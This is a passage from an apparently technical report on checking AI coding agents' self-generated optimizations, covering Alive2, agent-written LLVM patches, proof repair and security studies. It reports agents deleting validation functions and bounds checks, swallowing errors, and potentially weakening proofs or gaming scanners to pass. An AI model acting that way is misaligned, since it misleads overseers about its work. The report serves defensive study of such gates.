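- **What other code needs from it:** returned values, their order, error messages, stored data, running time, and the load it puts on shared resources.

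The reviewer marks every item the change alters, then finds and rechecks the constraints that depend on those items. Tools can do part of this by tracing calls and data through the code and selecting the tests that a change might affect. They won't find the dependency on the 30 ms delay, because no line of code refers to it. To find dependencies like that, someone has to measure the running system before and after the change and ask the people who maintain the neighbouring components.

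### Ariane 5: an assumption that stopped being true

On 4 June 1996 the European rocket Ariane 5 broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the cause to guidance software that was practically the same as on the previous rocket, Ariane 4.

The software converted a 64-bit number into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. To meet a target of at most 80% load on the guidance unit's computer, engineers did not protect every conversion against numbers that were too large. They identified seven variables at risk and protected four, because they believed that physical limits or a wide margin would keep the other three small enough. One of those three, a quantity related to horizontal speed, did stay small enough on Ariane 4. But Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast, and the number became too large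 about 30 seconds after lift-off.

In response, the software shut down the unit's processor. The backup unit ran the same software and had failed in the same way a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer treated diagnostic data from the failed unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles sharply, and the rocket broke apart. The failed calculation served no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off. Engineers had designed it to keep running so that Ariane 4 could restart an interrupted countdown quickly, and the project kept it so that the two rockets would share software.

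Here the local objective was a low processor load, and the global constraint was that guidance must keep working throughout the flight. The unprotected conversion was acceptable only under an assumption about the flight path, and that assumption became false when the project moved the code to another rocket. Reviewers had little chance of noticing this, because the Board found no justification for the missing protection in the source code, and the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the unit's specification. That omission is also why nobody tested the unit on that flight path. The Board concluded that a ground test with simulated flight data would have exposed the fault.

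Several of the Board's recommendations would suit a gate for self-generated changes. The Board told the project to identify every implicit assumption the code made about the values it received, to include flight-path data in specifications and tests, and to give justification documents the same attention as code. A gate could require an agent to list the assumptions behind each change, and reviewers could turn them into tests or runtime checks.

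The accident also shows how a runtime guard can fail. The guidance unit detected the error but then shut down its processor, which proved fatal. That response was designed for random hardware faults, where a working backup can take over, and could not help with a design error that both units shared. The Board suggested that the computers could have continued to send their best estimates instead.

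### How much evidence a change needs

Repeating every check after every change would be slow, and some earlier evidence may still be valid. Goswami (2026), in *Assurance Envelopes for Autonomous Coding Agents*, studies how to choose the evidence that a particular change needs. The evidence consists of results from earlier work, such as passing tests, type checks and proofs, and a set of rules states which conclusions follow from which results. Let $R$ be the properties that the change must preserve, $S$ the chosen evidence and $Cn(S)$ everything that follows from $S$ under the rules. The evidence is sufficient when

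$$R \subseteq Cn(S)$$

and an assurance envelope is the cheapest sufficient $S$.

Goswami applied this to records of earlier work by coding agents. A local change to one Rust program needed two pieces of evidence: a successful build and a check of all 30 combinations of state and event. If the change also had to preserve behaviour over sequences of events, it needed a check of 781 sequences as well. Another version of the program had passed the build and the local check but failed on sequences, so no selection of the existing evidence could support a change that depended on behaviour over sequences. In a version of the video game Pong, a new requirement on the ball's direction called for a value of at least 0.5. The old code's value was 0.481, although it passed all 21 existing tests.

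Some properties need several pieces of evidence. To establish that no invalid action could take effect in a system called IronBlocks, Goswami's rules required showing both that the system recognizes invalid actions and that its verdict controls what it submits. Similarly, if a permission cache clears its stored answer when it receives a revocation message, someone must test that the message clears the answer and also show that every way of revoking access sends the message.

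Goswami also tested a method that treats each piece as sufficient alone. On artificial test cases, it chose inadequate evidence in 135 of 267 evaluations. That proportion depends on how Goswami built the cases, so it doesn't estimate how often real gates make this mistake.

The largest limitation is that Goswami wrote the properties and rules by hand, for a few small programs. The method typically took less than 20 ms on a laptop processor to choose among 500 pieces of evidence, but it cannot determine whether the list of required properties is complete. For now, people still have to do the hard part, which is writing the constraints and doing the impact analysis. Goswami also did not test whether agents write better changes when they have the selected evidence.

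### Matching the check to the constraint

Besides tests and runtime guards, a gate can use static analysis, which examines code without running it, and load tests, which run the system under heavy or realistic traffic. It can also require a proof that a statement holds for every input within a mathematical model. No automatic method can settle every question about every program, so each check will miss some faults, reject some good code or sometimes give no answer.

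A sound check never accepts code that breaks the written constraint, though it may reject code that satisfies it. Priami proves that if a gate accepts only programs that pass a sound check, every accepted program satisfies its contract, however unreliable the program that wrote it. This guarantee, which ordinary tests don't give, matters when an agent generates thousands of candidates, because searching longer won't find one that breaks the constraint and still passes the check.

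| Constraint | Check | What the check misses |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden event, such as acting without permission | Test that revokes permission partway through a batch | Orders of events that nobody tried |
| Forbidden event | Static analysis that looks for a path around the permission check | Paths through code that the tool cannot follow |
| Forbidden event | Runtime guard placed before the action | Actions that reach the system by another route |
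| Secrecy | Paired tests that change only the secret | Secret values and inputs that nobody tried |
| Secrecy | Static analysis of how information flows | Leaks that arise only when components run together |
| Secrecy | Proof on two copies of the program | Anything outside the model, often including running time |
| Deadline | Load test with recorded production traffic | Rare delays that did not occur during the test |
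| Deadline | Proof of the longest possible running time | Hardware effects that the model leaves out |
| Deadline | Runtime guard that stops waiting at the limit | The answer itself, which still has to come from somewhere else |
| Resource ceiling, such as 256 MB per request | Load test with the largest expected inputs | Larger inputs, and slow growth that outlasts the test |
| Resource ceiling | Runtime guard that stops a request at the limit | The cause of the excess, so users may see failed requests |
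| Assumption about the environment | Test with data from the real environment | Changes in the environment after the test |
| Assumption about the environment | Proof that takes the assumption as given | Whether the assumption is true |
| Assumption about the environment | Runtime guard that checks the assumption during operation | Assumptions that nobody wrote down |

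## Checking that the program's behaviour is unchanged

The first requirement for an optimization is usually that it leaves the program's outputs unchanged. This system-wide constraint is easier to specify than most because the existing program already provides an output to compare against for every input. The acceptance gate can compare a self-generated change with the existing program in several ways, from a few tests that take seconds to a full mathematical proof that can take weeks.

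"The same" still needs a definition when a program calculates with fractions. Computers round after each operation, so in standard 64-bit arithmetic (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. An agent that splits a long sum across several processor cores changes the order of the additions, which can change the last digits of the result. The gate must either reject all such changes or have a stated limit on how much the results may differ.

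### Testing a shortcut that works for half its inputs

An 8-bit signed number ranges from −128 to 127. In arithmetic that wraps around, a result that is too large starts again from the bottom, so 127 + 1 gives −128. Suppose a function returns (x*2)/2 and an agent replaces this with x, which saves two operations. For x from −64 to 63, the doubled value fits and both versions return x. For x = 64, doubling gives 128, which wraps to −128, so the old version returns −64 after halving, while the new one returns 64. The versions disagree on every input outside the range from −64 to 63, which is 128 of the 256 possible inputs.

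People tend to pick small, convenient numbers for regression tests, the tests a project reruns after every change. If those tests run this function on 0, 1, −5 and 20, the new version passes.

Differential testing runs both versions on the same inputs and compares their outputs. Nobody has to work out the correct outputs, so a tool can generate thousands of inputs. If it draws them at random from all 256 values with equal probability, ten inputs will all miss the difference only about once in a thousand attempts. But if the inputs come from recorded traffic in which x stays between 0 and 50, even a million of them will miss it.

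In property-based testing, an engineer states a rule that every output must satisfy, and a tool generates inputs to try to break it. The old function always returns a number between −64 and 63, and the new one breaks that rule at x = 64. This method works even without an old version to compare against, but it finds only violations of the stated rule. The rule "if x is even, the result is even" is true of both versions, so testing it would not reveal the difference between them.

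Random tests are unlikely to find rare differences in behaviour. In 32-bit arithmetic that wraps around, x == −x is true for 0 and for −2,147,483,648, whose negative wraps back to itself. Replacing the comparison with x == 0 changes the answer for only that second number, out of about 4.3 billion possible inputs. A million random inputs have roughly a 0.02% chance of including it.

### Patches that pass the tests and patches that are correct

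Research on automated program repair shows that passing the tests can be a poor sign that a program is correct. Repair systems search for edits that fix a bug. One of them, GenProg, repeatedly varies a program and favours versions that pass more tests. In 2012, its developers reported that it had fixed 55 of 105 bugs in real C programs.

*An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) examines the patches from GenProg and two similar systems. It calls a patch plausible if the patched program gives the right output for every input in the test suite, and correct if the patch removes the defect.

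| System | Patches examined | Plausible | Correct | Defects correctly fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 414 | 110 | 5 | 2 of 105 |
| RSRepair | 120 | 44 | 4 | 2 of 24 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 3 | 3 of 105 |

Most of GenProg's patches were not even plausible, and GenProg accepted them because its testing set-up was faulty. For PHP, the script that ran the tests was itself written in PHP and ran on the patched version, so a patch could crash the script and GenProg would count the crash as a pass. For the image library libtiff, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only whether the program reported finishing without an error, not the image it produced.

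Of GenProg's 110 plausible patches, 104 amounted to deleting functionality. Typically, one test exercised a faulty feature and no test needed that feature to work, so removing it made the suite pass. In one libtiff case, the faulty code was a check against numbers that are too large. The patches removed the check and reopened an old security hole that let remote attackers run their own code. Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a system that can only remove functionality. It found plausible patches for 27 defects and correct ones for three, more of each than GenProg.

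Qi and colleagues repaired the testing set-up for GenProg and added tests that exposed its bad patches. GenProg then produced 13 new patches, all incorrect. After they added tests for those as well, it produced none. The stronger tests kept bad changes out, as a gate should, but did not enable GenProg's search to find correct patches.

These systems are old, and LLM agents have far more programming knowledge than GenProg had. But deletion is an even greater danger in optimization, because an agent can gain speed from any deletion that doesn't make a test fail, whereas a repair system deletes code only when that makes a test pass.

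### Asking a solver for an input that differs

An equivalence checker looks for an input on which the two versions disagree, and tries to prove that there is none. For the doubling function, it could simply try all 256 values. A function with two 64-bit inputs has $2^{128}$ combinations, so checkers reason about the bits instead. Let the bits of x be $b_7$ to $b_0$, where $b_7$ is 1 for negative numbers. Doubling moves every bit one place to the left and loses $b_7$. Halving the result moves the bits back and fills the gap with a copy of the leading bit, which is now $b_6$:

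$$
\begin{aligned}
x &= b_7\,b_6\,b_5\,b_4\,b_3\,b_2\,b_1\,b_0 \\
x \times 2 &= b_6\,b_5\,b_4\,b_3\,b_2\,b_1\,b_0\,0 \\
(x \times 2)/2 &= b_6\,b_6\,b_5\,b_4\,b_3\,b_2\,b_1\,b_0
\end{aligned}
$$

The first and last lines differ exactly when $b_7 \neq b_6$. The checker passes this condition to a solver, a program that either finds values satisfying a formula or proves that none exist. Here the solver sets $b_6$ to 1 and every other bit to 0, which gives 01000000, or 64. It could also have returned any other input whose top two bits differ, such as −128.

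If the function's contract guarantees that x lies between −64 and 63, the engineer can add that condition to the formula. The solver then proves that no allowed input makes the two versions behave differently, so the replacement is safe under the contract.

The checker can't determine which version is right. The old output of −64 for an input of 64 may well be a bug, and the new version may have fixed it by accident. Requiring the new version to match the old one would also preserve the old one's bugs, so someone has to decide whether the change in output is wanted.

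### How Alive2 checks a compiler's work

The most developed tools of this kind check compilers. LLVM is an open-source compiler framework for languages including C, C++, Rust and Swift. It translates a program into a simpler language, its intermediate representation (IR), and optimizes it there. In 2021 LLVM had about 2.6 million lines of code, too many to prove correct. Translation validation instead checks individual results. This shows that an optimization was correct for one input program, not for every program, as Lee, Kim and colleagues explain in *An SMT Encoding of LLVM's Memory Model*.

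Lopes, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Alive2*, describe a tool that does this for LLVM. It compares a function before and after optimization in four steps:

1. **Bound the loops.** A formula has a fixed length, but a loop can run any number of times. Alive2 therefore writes out the loop body a set number of times and leaves out runs that would need more.
2. **Encode both versions.** It turns each version into formulas that give the result for any input. Where the code branches, the formula contains both outcomes and the condition that selects between them. Other formulas describe the contents of memory.
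3. **Ask the solver.** It asks a solver called Z3 for an input on which the new version can do something the old one could not.
4. **Read the answer.** If the solver finds an input, Alive2 reports it as a counterexample. If the solver proves that none exists, the optimization is valid within the bounds. The solver may also run out of time or memory.

Let $B(I)$ be the set of outcomes that a version may produce on input $I$, where an outcome includes the returned value and the final state of memory. Leaving out some technical conditions, the solver searches for

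$$\exists\, I, O:\quad O \in B_{\text{new}}(I) \;\wedge\; O \notin B_{\text{old}}(I)$$

The formula uses sets because LLVM does not fully specify the results of some operations. Lopes and Regehr explain in *Alive2 Part 1* that compilers often change a program's meaning in allowed ways, so Alive2 checks refinement instead of strict equality.

Whether a rewrite is correct can therefore depend on the rules of the language. C leaves the result undefined when ordinary signed arithmetic overflows, and LLVM can mark an operation as assumed not to overflow. If the doubling step has that mark, any result is acceptable for x = 64, where the doubling overflows, so replacing (x*2)/2 with x becomes correct for every input.

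The same method would catch the cached permission check from the start of this report. Alive2 assumes that a call to an unknown function may change memory, so a second call can return a different result. The solver can therefore find a case where the first permission check returns "allowed" and the second returns "refused". In that case the old version stops and the cached version continues, so the checker reports the difference.

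### What a positive answer covers

Alive2 checks a loop only up to a set number of passes, so it can miss errors that occur later. Suppose an agent rewrites a loop to keep its count in an unsigned 8-bit variable, which can hold at most 255. The loop goes wrong on pass 256, but a checker limited to 64 passes will miss the error. Raising this limit makes the formulas larger and the solver more likely to run out of time or memory.

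The answer also depends on how well the tool models the language. Lopes and colleagues tested Alive2 on 36 randomly chosen LLVM bugs reported by others, and it caught 29. It missed five because it didn't account for function calls that change a caller's local variables, which can happen when the called function has the variable's address. Another bug appeared only after about 65,000 loop iterations, and the last involved an infinite loop, which Alive2 did not support. The solver, Z3, can also be wrong, and the team found six bugs in it that undermined the soundness of its answers.

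Automated checkers often can't determine whether a change preserves behaviour. Lopes and colleagues ran Alive2 while compiling five programs, including the database SQLite, and checked about 24,400 pairs of functions that the optimizer had changed. Alive2 proved about 22% of them correct and found 84 violations. About 53% used features it did not support, and 24% ran out of time or memory. The tool may have improved in the five years since, but a gate still needs a rule for inconclusive results. The safe rule is to treat them as unproven and require other evidence.

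Even with these gaps, Alive2 found errors that tests had missed. LLVM's test suite compares the text of the optimized code with an answer stored by developers, so if the stored answer is wrong, the test passes anyway. Alive2 flagged 121 cases in this suite, though 15 came from faults in Alive2 or from tests designed to fail. Lopes and colleagues reported 47 new bugs to LLVM's developers.

Alive2 compares one function at a time, and only in LLVM's IR, so it suits a change inside a single function better than one that reorganises a whole service. For larger changes, differential testing is usually the strongest practical check.

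### Agents that patch the compiler

Two studies from July 2026 used Alive2 to judge agents that write optimizations for LLVM. A mistake in one of these optimizations can damage every program that contains the affected pattern. Both studies used missed optimizations, which are cases where developers had reported that LLVM failed to simplify some code.

In one such case, the code shifts the binary number 100 (decimal 4) to the right by x places and keeps the last bit. That bit is 1 only if x is 2, so the compiler can replace the calculation with the test x == 2. LLVM's developers generalised the fix to every power of two and to numbers such as 15 (binary 1111), for which the last bit is 1 only if x is below 4. An agent's patch handled the powers of two but missed numbers like 15.

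Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Implement Missed Compiler Optimizations?*, built 19 such tasks from fixes that LLVM had merged since September 2025. They gave agents the original issue report and the code from before the fix, and ran each model three times per task. They altered the developers' test programs to produce up to 1,000 variants per task. A patch counted as valid if, on every variant they used, Alive2 confirmed the result and a cost estimator did not rate the optimized code slower than the unoptimized code. The table gives percentages of runs.

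| Model | Builds | Passes developers' tests | Valid on all variants | Valid and never slower than developers' patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 25 | 68 | 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 28 | 47 | 28 |
| GPT 5.4 | 100 | 19 | 63 | 23 |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 98 | 18 | 54 | 19 |

The developers' tests sometimes rejected patches that were better than the developers' own and accepted ones that were worse. One test adds up eight copies of a one-bit number, which always gives 0 in one-bit arithmetic. Agents' patches reduced the code to 0, but the test rejected this because it checked for the longer code that the developers' patch produced. Xu and colleagues later submitted the improvement to LLVM, which merged it. On another task, all three of Sonnet's patches passed the tests but gave slower code than the developers' patch on some variants, in one case by repeating a comparison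 the program had already made.

A patch fails if it rewrites even one program incorrectly, so the agents seem much safer when results are counted per test program than per patch. Their results were valid on 97.0% to 98.5% of programs, against 98.4% for the developers' patches. Sonnet and the developers produced no incorrect rewrites on any of the 19 tasks, while Gemini did so on four, GPT 5.4 on five and GPT 5.4 mini on seven. Every model also wrote at least one patch that made the optimizer fail to finish properly, for instance because a new rule and an existing one kept undoing each other.

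Guan, Wang and Li (2026), in *Understanding Agent-Based Patching of Compiler Missed Optimizations*, studied how closely the cases an agent's patch handles match those the developers intended to cover. They used 43 issues and, unlike Xu and colleagues, gave the agents a tool that provided feedback from Alive2 during the work. They compared each patch with the developers' own by running the developers' tests, which the agents had not seen, and by generating extra programs to look for differences. The table counts issues.

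| Model | Fails on reported case | Narrower than developers' patch | Partly overlaps | Same range | Broader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 11 | 4 | 4 | 18 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 16 | 5 | 4 | 14 | 4 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 16 | 9 | 4 | 11 | 3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 17 | 11 | 3 | 10 | 2 |

GPT-5.5 optimized the reported case in 32 of the 43 issues, and in 24 it covered at least the range of cases that the developers covered. Telling the agents to handle more general patterns did not help. GPT-5.5 stayed at 24 issues, the other three models covered that range in fewer issues than before, and Kimi K2.5 failed on the reported case in 24 issues instead of 17. Examples from earlier LLVM changes worked better. When given the three most similar past cases, GPT-5.5 matched the developers' range in 22 issues instead of 18.

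A gate needs to distinguish incorrect patches, which are regressions, from patches that are too narrow, which are missed opportunities. A single pass rate for "matching the developers" does not separate them. Both studies are also small, and more capable models have appeared since.

Xu and colleagues note that LLVM's reviewers reject even valid patches if they break the project's coding conventions, and may reject ones that add complexity without making code meaningfully faster. The agents' patches added a net average of 27 to 44 lines, compared with 18 for the developers' patches. Agents tended to add new rules where a developer might have reworked an existing one, which leaves more code to maintain even when every output is correct.

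### Keeping a full proof up to date

A full proof has no loop bound and covers every input the specification allows. Engineers write it in a proof assistant, a program that checks each step. But the proof applies to only one version of the code, so changing the code usually means changing the proof.

*AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* (Wang, 2026) describes such a repair. CertiGC is a garbage collector, the part of a running program that frees memory the program can no longer reach. To save time, it often examines only recently created objects. The original proof relied on older objects never pointing to newer ones, which was true because programs could not modify objects after creating them. A later version of CertiGC allows modification, so an old object can hold the only pointer to a new one. A collector that examined only new objects could then free memory still in use, so the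 later version keeps a list of pointers from old objects to new ones.

This made the central assumption of the old proof false. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, proposed replacing it with the condition that every pointer from an old object to a new one must be on the list. Wang judged this the right condition, and Codex did much of the work of revising the proof to use it. Between 22 April and 3 May 2026, the work took 415 prompts from Wang and about 59 hours of activity in the Codex sessions. The project's history for those days shows 13,340 lines added and 3,557 removed, including any edits Wang made by hand. People had already spent over a year preparing the code and parts of the proof.

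The proof assistant accepted the main theorem on 29 April. Two days later, an audit found that the specification of the C code still required that no old object point to a new one, a condition left over from the original proof. Every step of the proof was valid, but the result for the C code excluded the programs the extension was meant to support. The proof assistant could not detect that the condition no longer belonged there. Removing it and tidying the proof took another 81 prompts.

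This single project was led by a specialist and had no comparison group, so it cannot show how much time the agent saved. It does suggest that an agent can write the proof at a gate, because the proof assistant will catch a bad step. A person should approve any change to the theorem, definitions or assumptions, since an agent could make a proof easier by weakening what it proves. Wang worked under a similar rule, which required discussion before Codex changed a definition. Even with an agent's help, a repair that takes twelve days is too slow for a system that changes its code every hour. Full proofs are more practical for small, stable components that many others rely on.

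### What equal outputs leave out

Alive2 does not model running time, so Xu and colleagues estimated it with a separate tool. The developers' patches failed the team's validity check on 288 test programs. Of these, 287 failed because the tool estimated that the patched code was slower than before, by 100 or more processor cycles in 21 cases.

A change that keeps every output the same can also expose a secret. Suppose a function copies a password into temporary memory, uses it and overwrites it with zeros. An optimizer may delete the overwrite because the program never reads that memory again. The function still returns the same result on every input, but the password stays in memory, where another fault could expose it. Alive2 can also miss leaks that refinement permits.

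Engineers can extend the model to cover some effects beyond the outputs. They can track memory use by adding a counter that rises with each allocation, then prove that the counter never ends higher in the new version than in the old one. Running time is harder to include because it depends on the processor and on what else is running.

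## Checking security and authorization

Protective code often has no effect on the result of an ordinary run. A permission check that always passes, a write that erases a key nobody will read again, and a password comparison that takes equally long for every guess all slow the program down, so optimizing for speed tends to remove them. To catch these removals, the gate has to test the unusual cases that the code protects against.

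### How an improvement removes protection

An agent often deletes a check because it looks redundant. For example, a web service might reject file names containing "..", which could lead out of a user's folder, and the storage function behind it might repeat the test. As long as every call comes through the web service, the second test never rejects anything, so an agent is right to call it redundant. But if the agent deletes that test, the protection fails when another team adds a nightly import job that calls the storage function directly.

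A change can also leave the check in place but route requests around it. *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) describes an old fault in Home Assistant, a home-automation program. It served its error log as a static file, which bypassed the login check, so anyone on the network could read it. Another program, html-sanitizer, ran its steps in the wrong order. It removed dangerous tags from a web page before converting unusual characters to their standard forms, so an attacker could write a tag with full-width brackets, which passed as plain text and then turned into real brackets.

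A service can keep using a cached decision after it is no longer valid, as the cached permission check did. This can happen even when nobody revokes anything. If a login token expires at 12:00 and the service caches "valid" for 15 minutes at 11:55, it accepts the token until 12:10. The cache should keep the answer for 15 minutes or the token's remaining life, whichever is shorter.

A cache can also show one user's data to another. If a service caches finished pages by URL alone, the first person to open `/account` fills the cache, and the next visitor sees that person's account. Tests that log in as only one user won't catch this.

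### Sessions that reached the wrong user

In March 2021, GitHub logged out all its users after two people reported suddenly being logged in as somebody else. According to "How we found and fixed a rare race condition in our session handling" (GitHub, 2021), performance work contributed directly to the problem. Engineers had moved the check of which features a user had enabled out of the request and into a background thread, which refreshed the answer at intervals while requests ran.

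GitHub's web server, Unicorn, handled one request at a time in each process and reused a single object to hold the details of each request in turn. Those details included the session cookie, which identifies a logged-in user. With the new thread running, the following could happen:

1. A visitor who isn't logged in makes a request, and the error-reporting code keeps a reference to the shared object.
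2. An error occurs in the background thread, which starts to prepare a report.
3. Ada's request arrives and fills the shared object. The report needs to know the current user, so the background thread looks in the object and finds Ada's session.
4. Ada's request ends and Ben's begins. The background thread finishes its lookup and writes Ada's session cookie into the object, which now belongs to Ben's request.
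5. Ben's browser receives Ada's cookie, and he is logged in as Ada.

GitHub estimated that this affected fewer than 0.001% of logged-in sessions, over less than two weeks in total. It removed the background thread and later made sure every request got its own object.

Reusing the object was safe while nothing outlived a request, and the new thread broke that assumption. A reviewer who saw only the code for the feature check had no reason to think about cookies. Ordinary tests were also unlikely to catch the fault, since it needed a background error and three requests in a particular order within one process. A better test sends interleaved requests from many users to the same process, triggers errors in the background, and confirms that each response carries only its own user's identity. The service can also check this in production, just before it sends each response.

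### Secrets that a correct compiler exposes

*The Correctness-Security Gap in Compiler Optimization* (D'Silva, Payer and Song, 2015) explains how a compiler can follow all its rules and still undo a programmer's precautions. One example is the deleted overwrite that left a password in memory, the result of an optimization called dead store elimination. Even a mathematical proof that the compiler is correct doesn't rule this out, because the proof covers only what the program returns and what it exchanges with the outside world, not what it leaves in memory. Inlining, which copies a function's body into its caller to avoid the overhead of a call, can have a similar effect, because the function's secrets may then stay in memory for as long as the caller runs.

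The C language now has a function, `memset_explicit`, that can erase a key from memory without the compiler removing the erasure. An agent might replace it with the ordinary `memset` to tidy the code. The compiler may then remove the erasure, and every functional test would still pass. A tester can check for this by running the program with a recognisable key and searching its memory afterwards. The program has to be compiled with its usual optimizations, because they can remove the erasure even though the line remains in the source code. The search can miss copies that the operating system has written to disk.

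Running time can give away a secret too. The following function compares a 16-byte token from a user with the correct one:

```
diff = 0
for i in range(16):
    diff = diff | (guess[i] ^ token[i])
return diff == 0
```

A constant-time check of a 16-byte secret always examines all 16 bytes. An agent could make it faster by returning "no" at the first byte that differs. The two versions would agree on every input, so an equivalence checker would accept the change. But a guess with a correct first byte would now take slightly longer to fail. An attacker who can measure that difference could try up to 256 values for the first byte, keep the slowest, and repeat the process for each remaining byte. That takes at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses instead of up to $2^{128}$, plus repeats to average out noise.

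Cryptographers avoid this with constant-time code, in which secrets never influence which branch the program takes or which memory addresses it uses. Let $\ell(P, x, k)$ be the sequence of branches and addresses when program $P$ runs on public input $x$ and secret $k$. The program is constant-time if

$$\forall\, x, k, k':\quad \ell(P, x, k) = \ell(P, x, k')$$

The formula compares two runs, so the property it defines is a hyperproperty. A compiler can preserve the results of each single run and still break that property.

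CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness, had this gap because its original theorem does not cover $\ell$. Barthe, Blazy and colleagues closed it in *Formal Verification of a Constant-Time Preserving C Compiler* (2020) by proving a second theorem, that if the source program is constant-time, so is the compiled one. They first changed parts of the compiler that could have introduced leaks. Then they added branches and addresses to the formal definitions of the languages CompCert translates through, and proved that each translation step preserves the property. They reused much of the old proof but could not derive the new theorem from it.

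The guarantee applies only if the source code is already constant-time. If an agent adds the early return to the source, the compiler preserves the leak. The model also leaves out some hardware effects, such as a processor starting to execute a branch before determining whether the program will take it. A gate for self-generated changes to cryptographic code should therefore check the outputs and recheck the constant-time property on the compiled program.

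### What repeated edits by a language model do to security

Researchers can prove which properties of a program a compiler's fixed rules preserve. Language models don't edit code by fixed rules, so the evidence about them comes from experiments in which a model edits the same code repeatedly.

In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) started with ten C and Java programs that analysis tools and experts had found free of vulnerabilities. GPT-4o revised each program ten times in a row under each of four kinds of instruction, without human intervention, producing 400 versions. In *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with GPT-4o on 24 short Python and Java programs, making 96 chains of ten edits. In 43.7% of the chains, Semgrep, a static analyser, reported more vulnerabilities at the end than at the start.

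| Instruction | Shukla and colleagues: vulnerabilities | Of these, critical | Chen and colleagues: chains worse after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make it faster | 124 | 37 | 38.2% |
| Add features | 158 | 29 | 52.8% |
| Improve security | 38 | 7 | 28.6% |
| Improve it, with no aim given | 67 | 14 | 44.5% |

Asking for speed produced the most critical vulnerabilities. In one case, the model removed the bounds checks from a memory allocator in the first round to improve performance. By the seventh round, it had written its own memory pool, which kept using memory after releasing it. Asking for security reduced the damage but did not prevent it, partly because the model replaced standard cryptographic functions with faulty ones of its own.

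These figures are rough. With 24 chains per instruction, every percentage in the last column should be a multiple of about 4.2, and none is. The often-cited 37.6% rise in critical vulnerabilities after five rounds appears only in the abstract of Shukla and colleagues' paper, without the underlying counts. GPT-4o also dates from 2024, which is old for a coding agent. Chen and colleagues found that 10.5% of chains got worse with GPT-5-Nano, 6.2% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.2% with DeepSeek-V3. These rates don't show a large improvement over GPT-4o's 43.7%, because the later test counted only critical and high-severity vulnerabilities.

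A larger study, *Does Fixing Break Security?* (Agyekum and Santos, 2026), covers the files that describe an organisation's cloud set-up, such as its servers, storage and access rules. In 5,968 attempts, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Mistral Large wrote such a file and then repaired it up to five times, using error messages from validation tools. A regression here is a security check that passed before a repair and failed after it. In 79.0% of the repairs with a regression, the model had added, removed or replaced whole resources, and the new version lacked settings that the old one had. These repairs changed 140 lines on average, compared with 54 for the others.

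That percentage may overstate the role of restructuring. The classification tested for restructuring first, so a repair that both restructured the file and deleted a security setting counted only as restructuring. Still, a gate can easily measure the size of a change, and a large rewrite with a small claimed speed gain deserves a closer look. The study's models are also old, since data collection began in December 2024.

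Security can also improve over repeated edits. In *Secure Code Generation at Scale with Reflexion* (Datta, Aljohani and Do, 2025), five open models wrote programs for 1,404 tasks. After each attempt, a static analyser reported weaknesses and the model revised its code. Over three rounds, the average share of programs with no reported weakness rose from 70.74% to 79.43%, with 6 of the 8.69 percentage points gained in the first round. In any one round, only about 1% or 2% of programs went from secure to insecure.

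The feedback probably explains the difference. The models in this study received a list of specific weaknesses each time, whereas the GPT-4o experiments gave a general instruction, usually about something other than security. But the same analyser supplied the feedback and the final score, and no functional tests confirmed that the revised programs still worked. A model could have raised its score by removing the feature that the analyser flagged. The models were again old, including CodeLlama from 2023.

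### How far to trust a scanner's count

Static analysers look for known patterns of dangerous code but are much worse at detecting when useful code has been removed. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a user asked the model to simplify some database code, and it deleted the function `validate_user_input`. Two static analysers reported nothing new because the remaining code still built its queries safely. In response to another request, to improve performance, the model replaced specific error handling with a block that silently ignored every error.

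A gate that rejects any change with new scanner warnings therefore offers limited protection. Chen and colleagues tested one with GPT-5-Nano, and none of the 96 chains got worse by Semgrep's count. But Claude Opus 4.5, acting as a reviewer, found more hidden security problems at the end than at the start in 20 chains (20.8%), compared with 12 (12.5%) without the gate. Chen and colleagues suggest that passing the scan leads the model to attempt larger rewrites, but the difference could easily be chance. The experiment shows that the scanner missed many problems, but it is weak evidence that using one makes security worse.

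Their own gate adds a list of protective elements, such as functions whose names begin with `validate` or `auth`, and rejects any change that removes one without an approved replacement. It also limits how many lines a change may alter. With this gate, the reviewer found more hidden problems in only two of 96 chains (2.1%). The gate rejected 39% of proposals, and the models completed 77% of the requested edits, compared with 100% without a gate. A list like this is easy to add to any acceptance gate, but it doesn't check whether the program still calls the function in the right place, so tests are still necessary.

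Scanner counts can also be too high. In the cloud study, 13.8% of attempts had at least one regression under a broad definition, but only 3.3% did under a strict one. The broad definition counts a regression if a check passed for any resource before the repair and failed for any resource after it. If one storage bucket is encrypted and another isn't, this counts as a regression even when the repair changes neither. The strict definition requires the check to pass for every resource before the repair and fail for every resource after it, so it misses a repair that removes encryption from one of two buckets. The true rate is probably between the two. A gate avoids both errors by comparing results for each resource separately.

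In his own tests, run alongside his review, Kadam found a similar weakness in techniques meant to make code more secure. The techniques reduced scanner warnings far more often than they raised the share of programs that both worked and passed security tests. Fewer warnings are therefore poor evidence that a change is safe, though a new warning is still a good reason to inspect the change.

### Code that works but is insecure

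Benchmarks that attack the finished program give stronger evidence than scanners. BaxBench does this for web servers, and its exploits broke about half of the working programs. SusVibes does it for changes to large existing projects.

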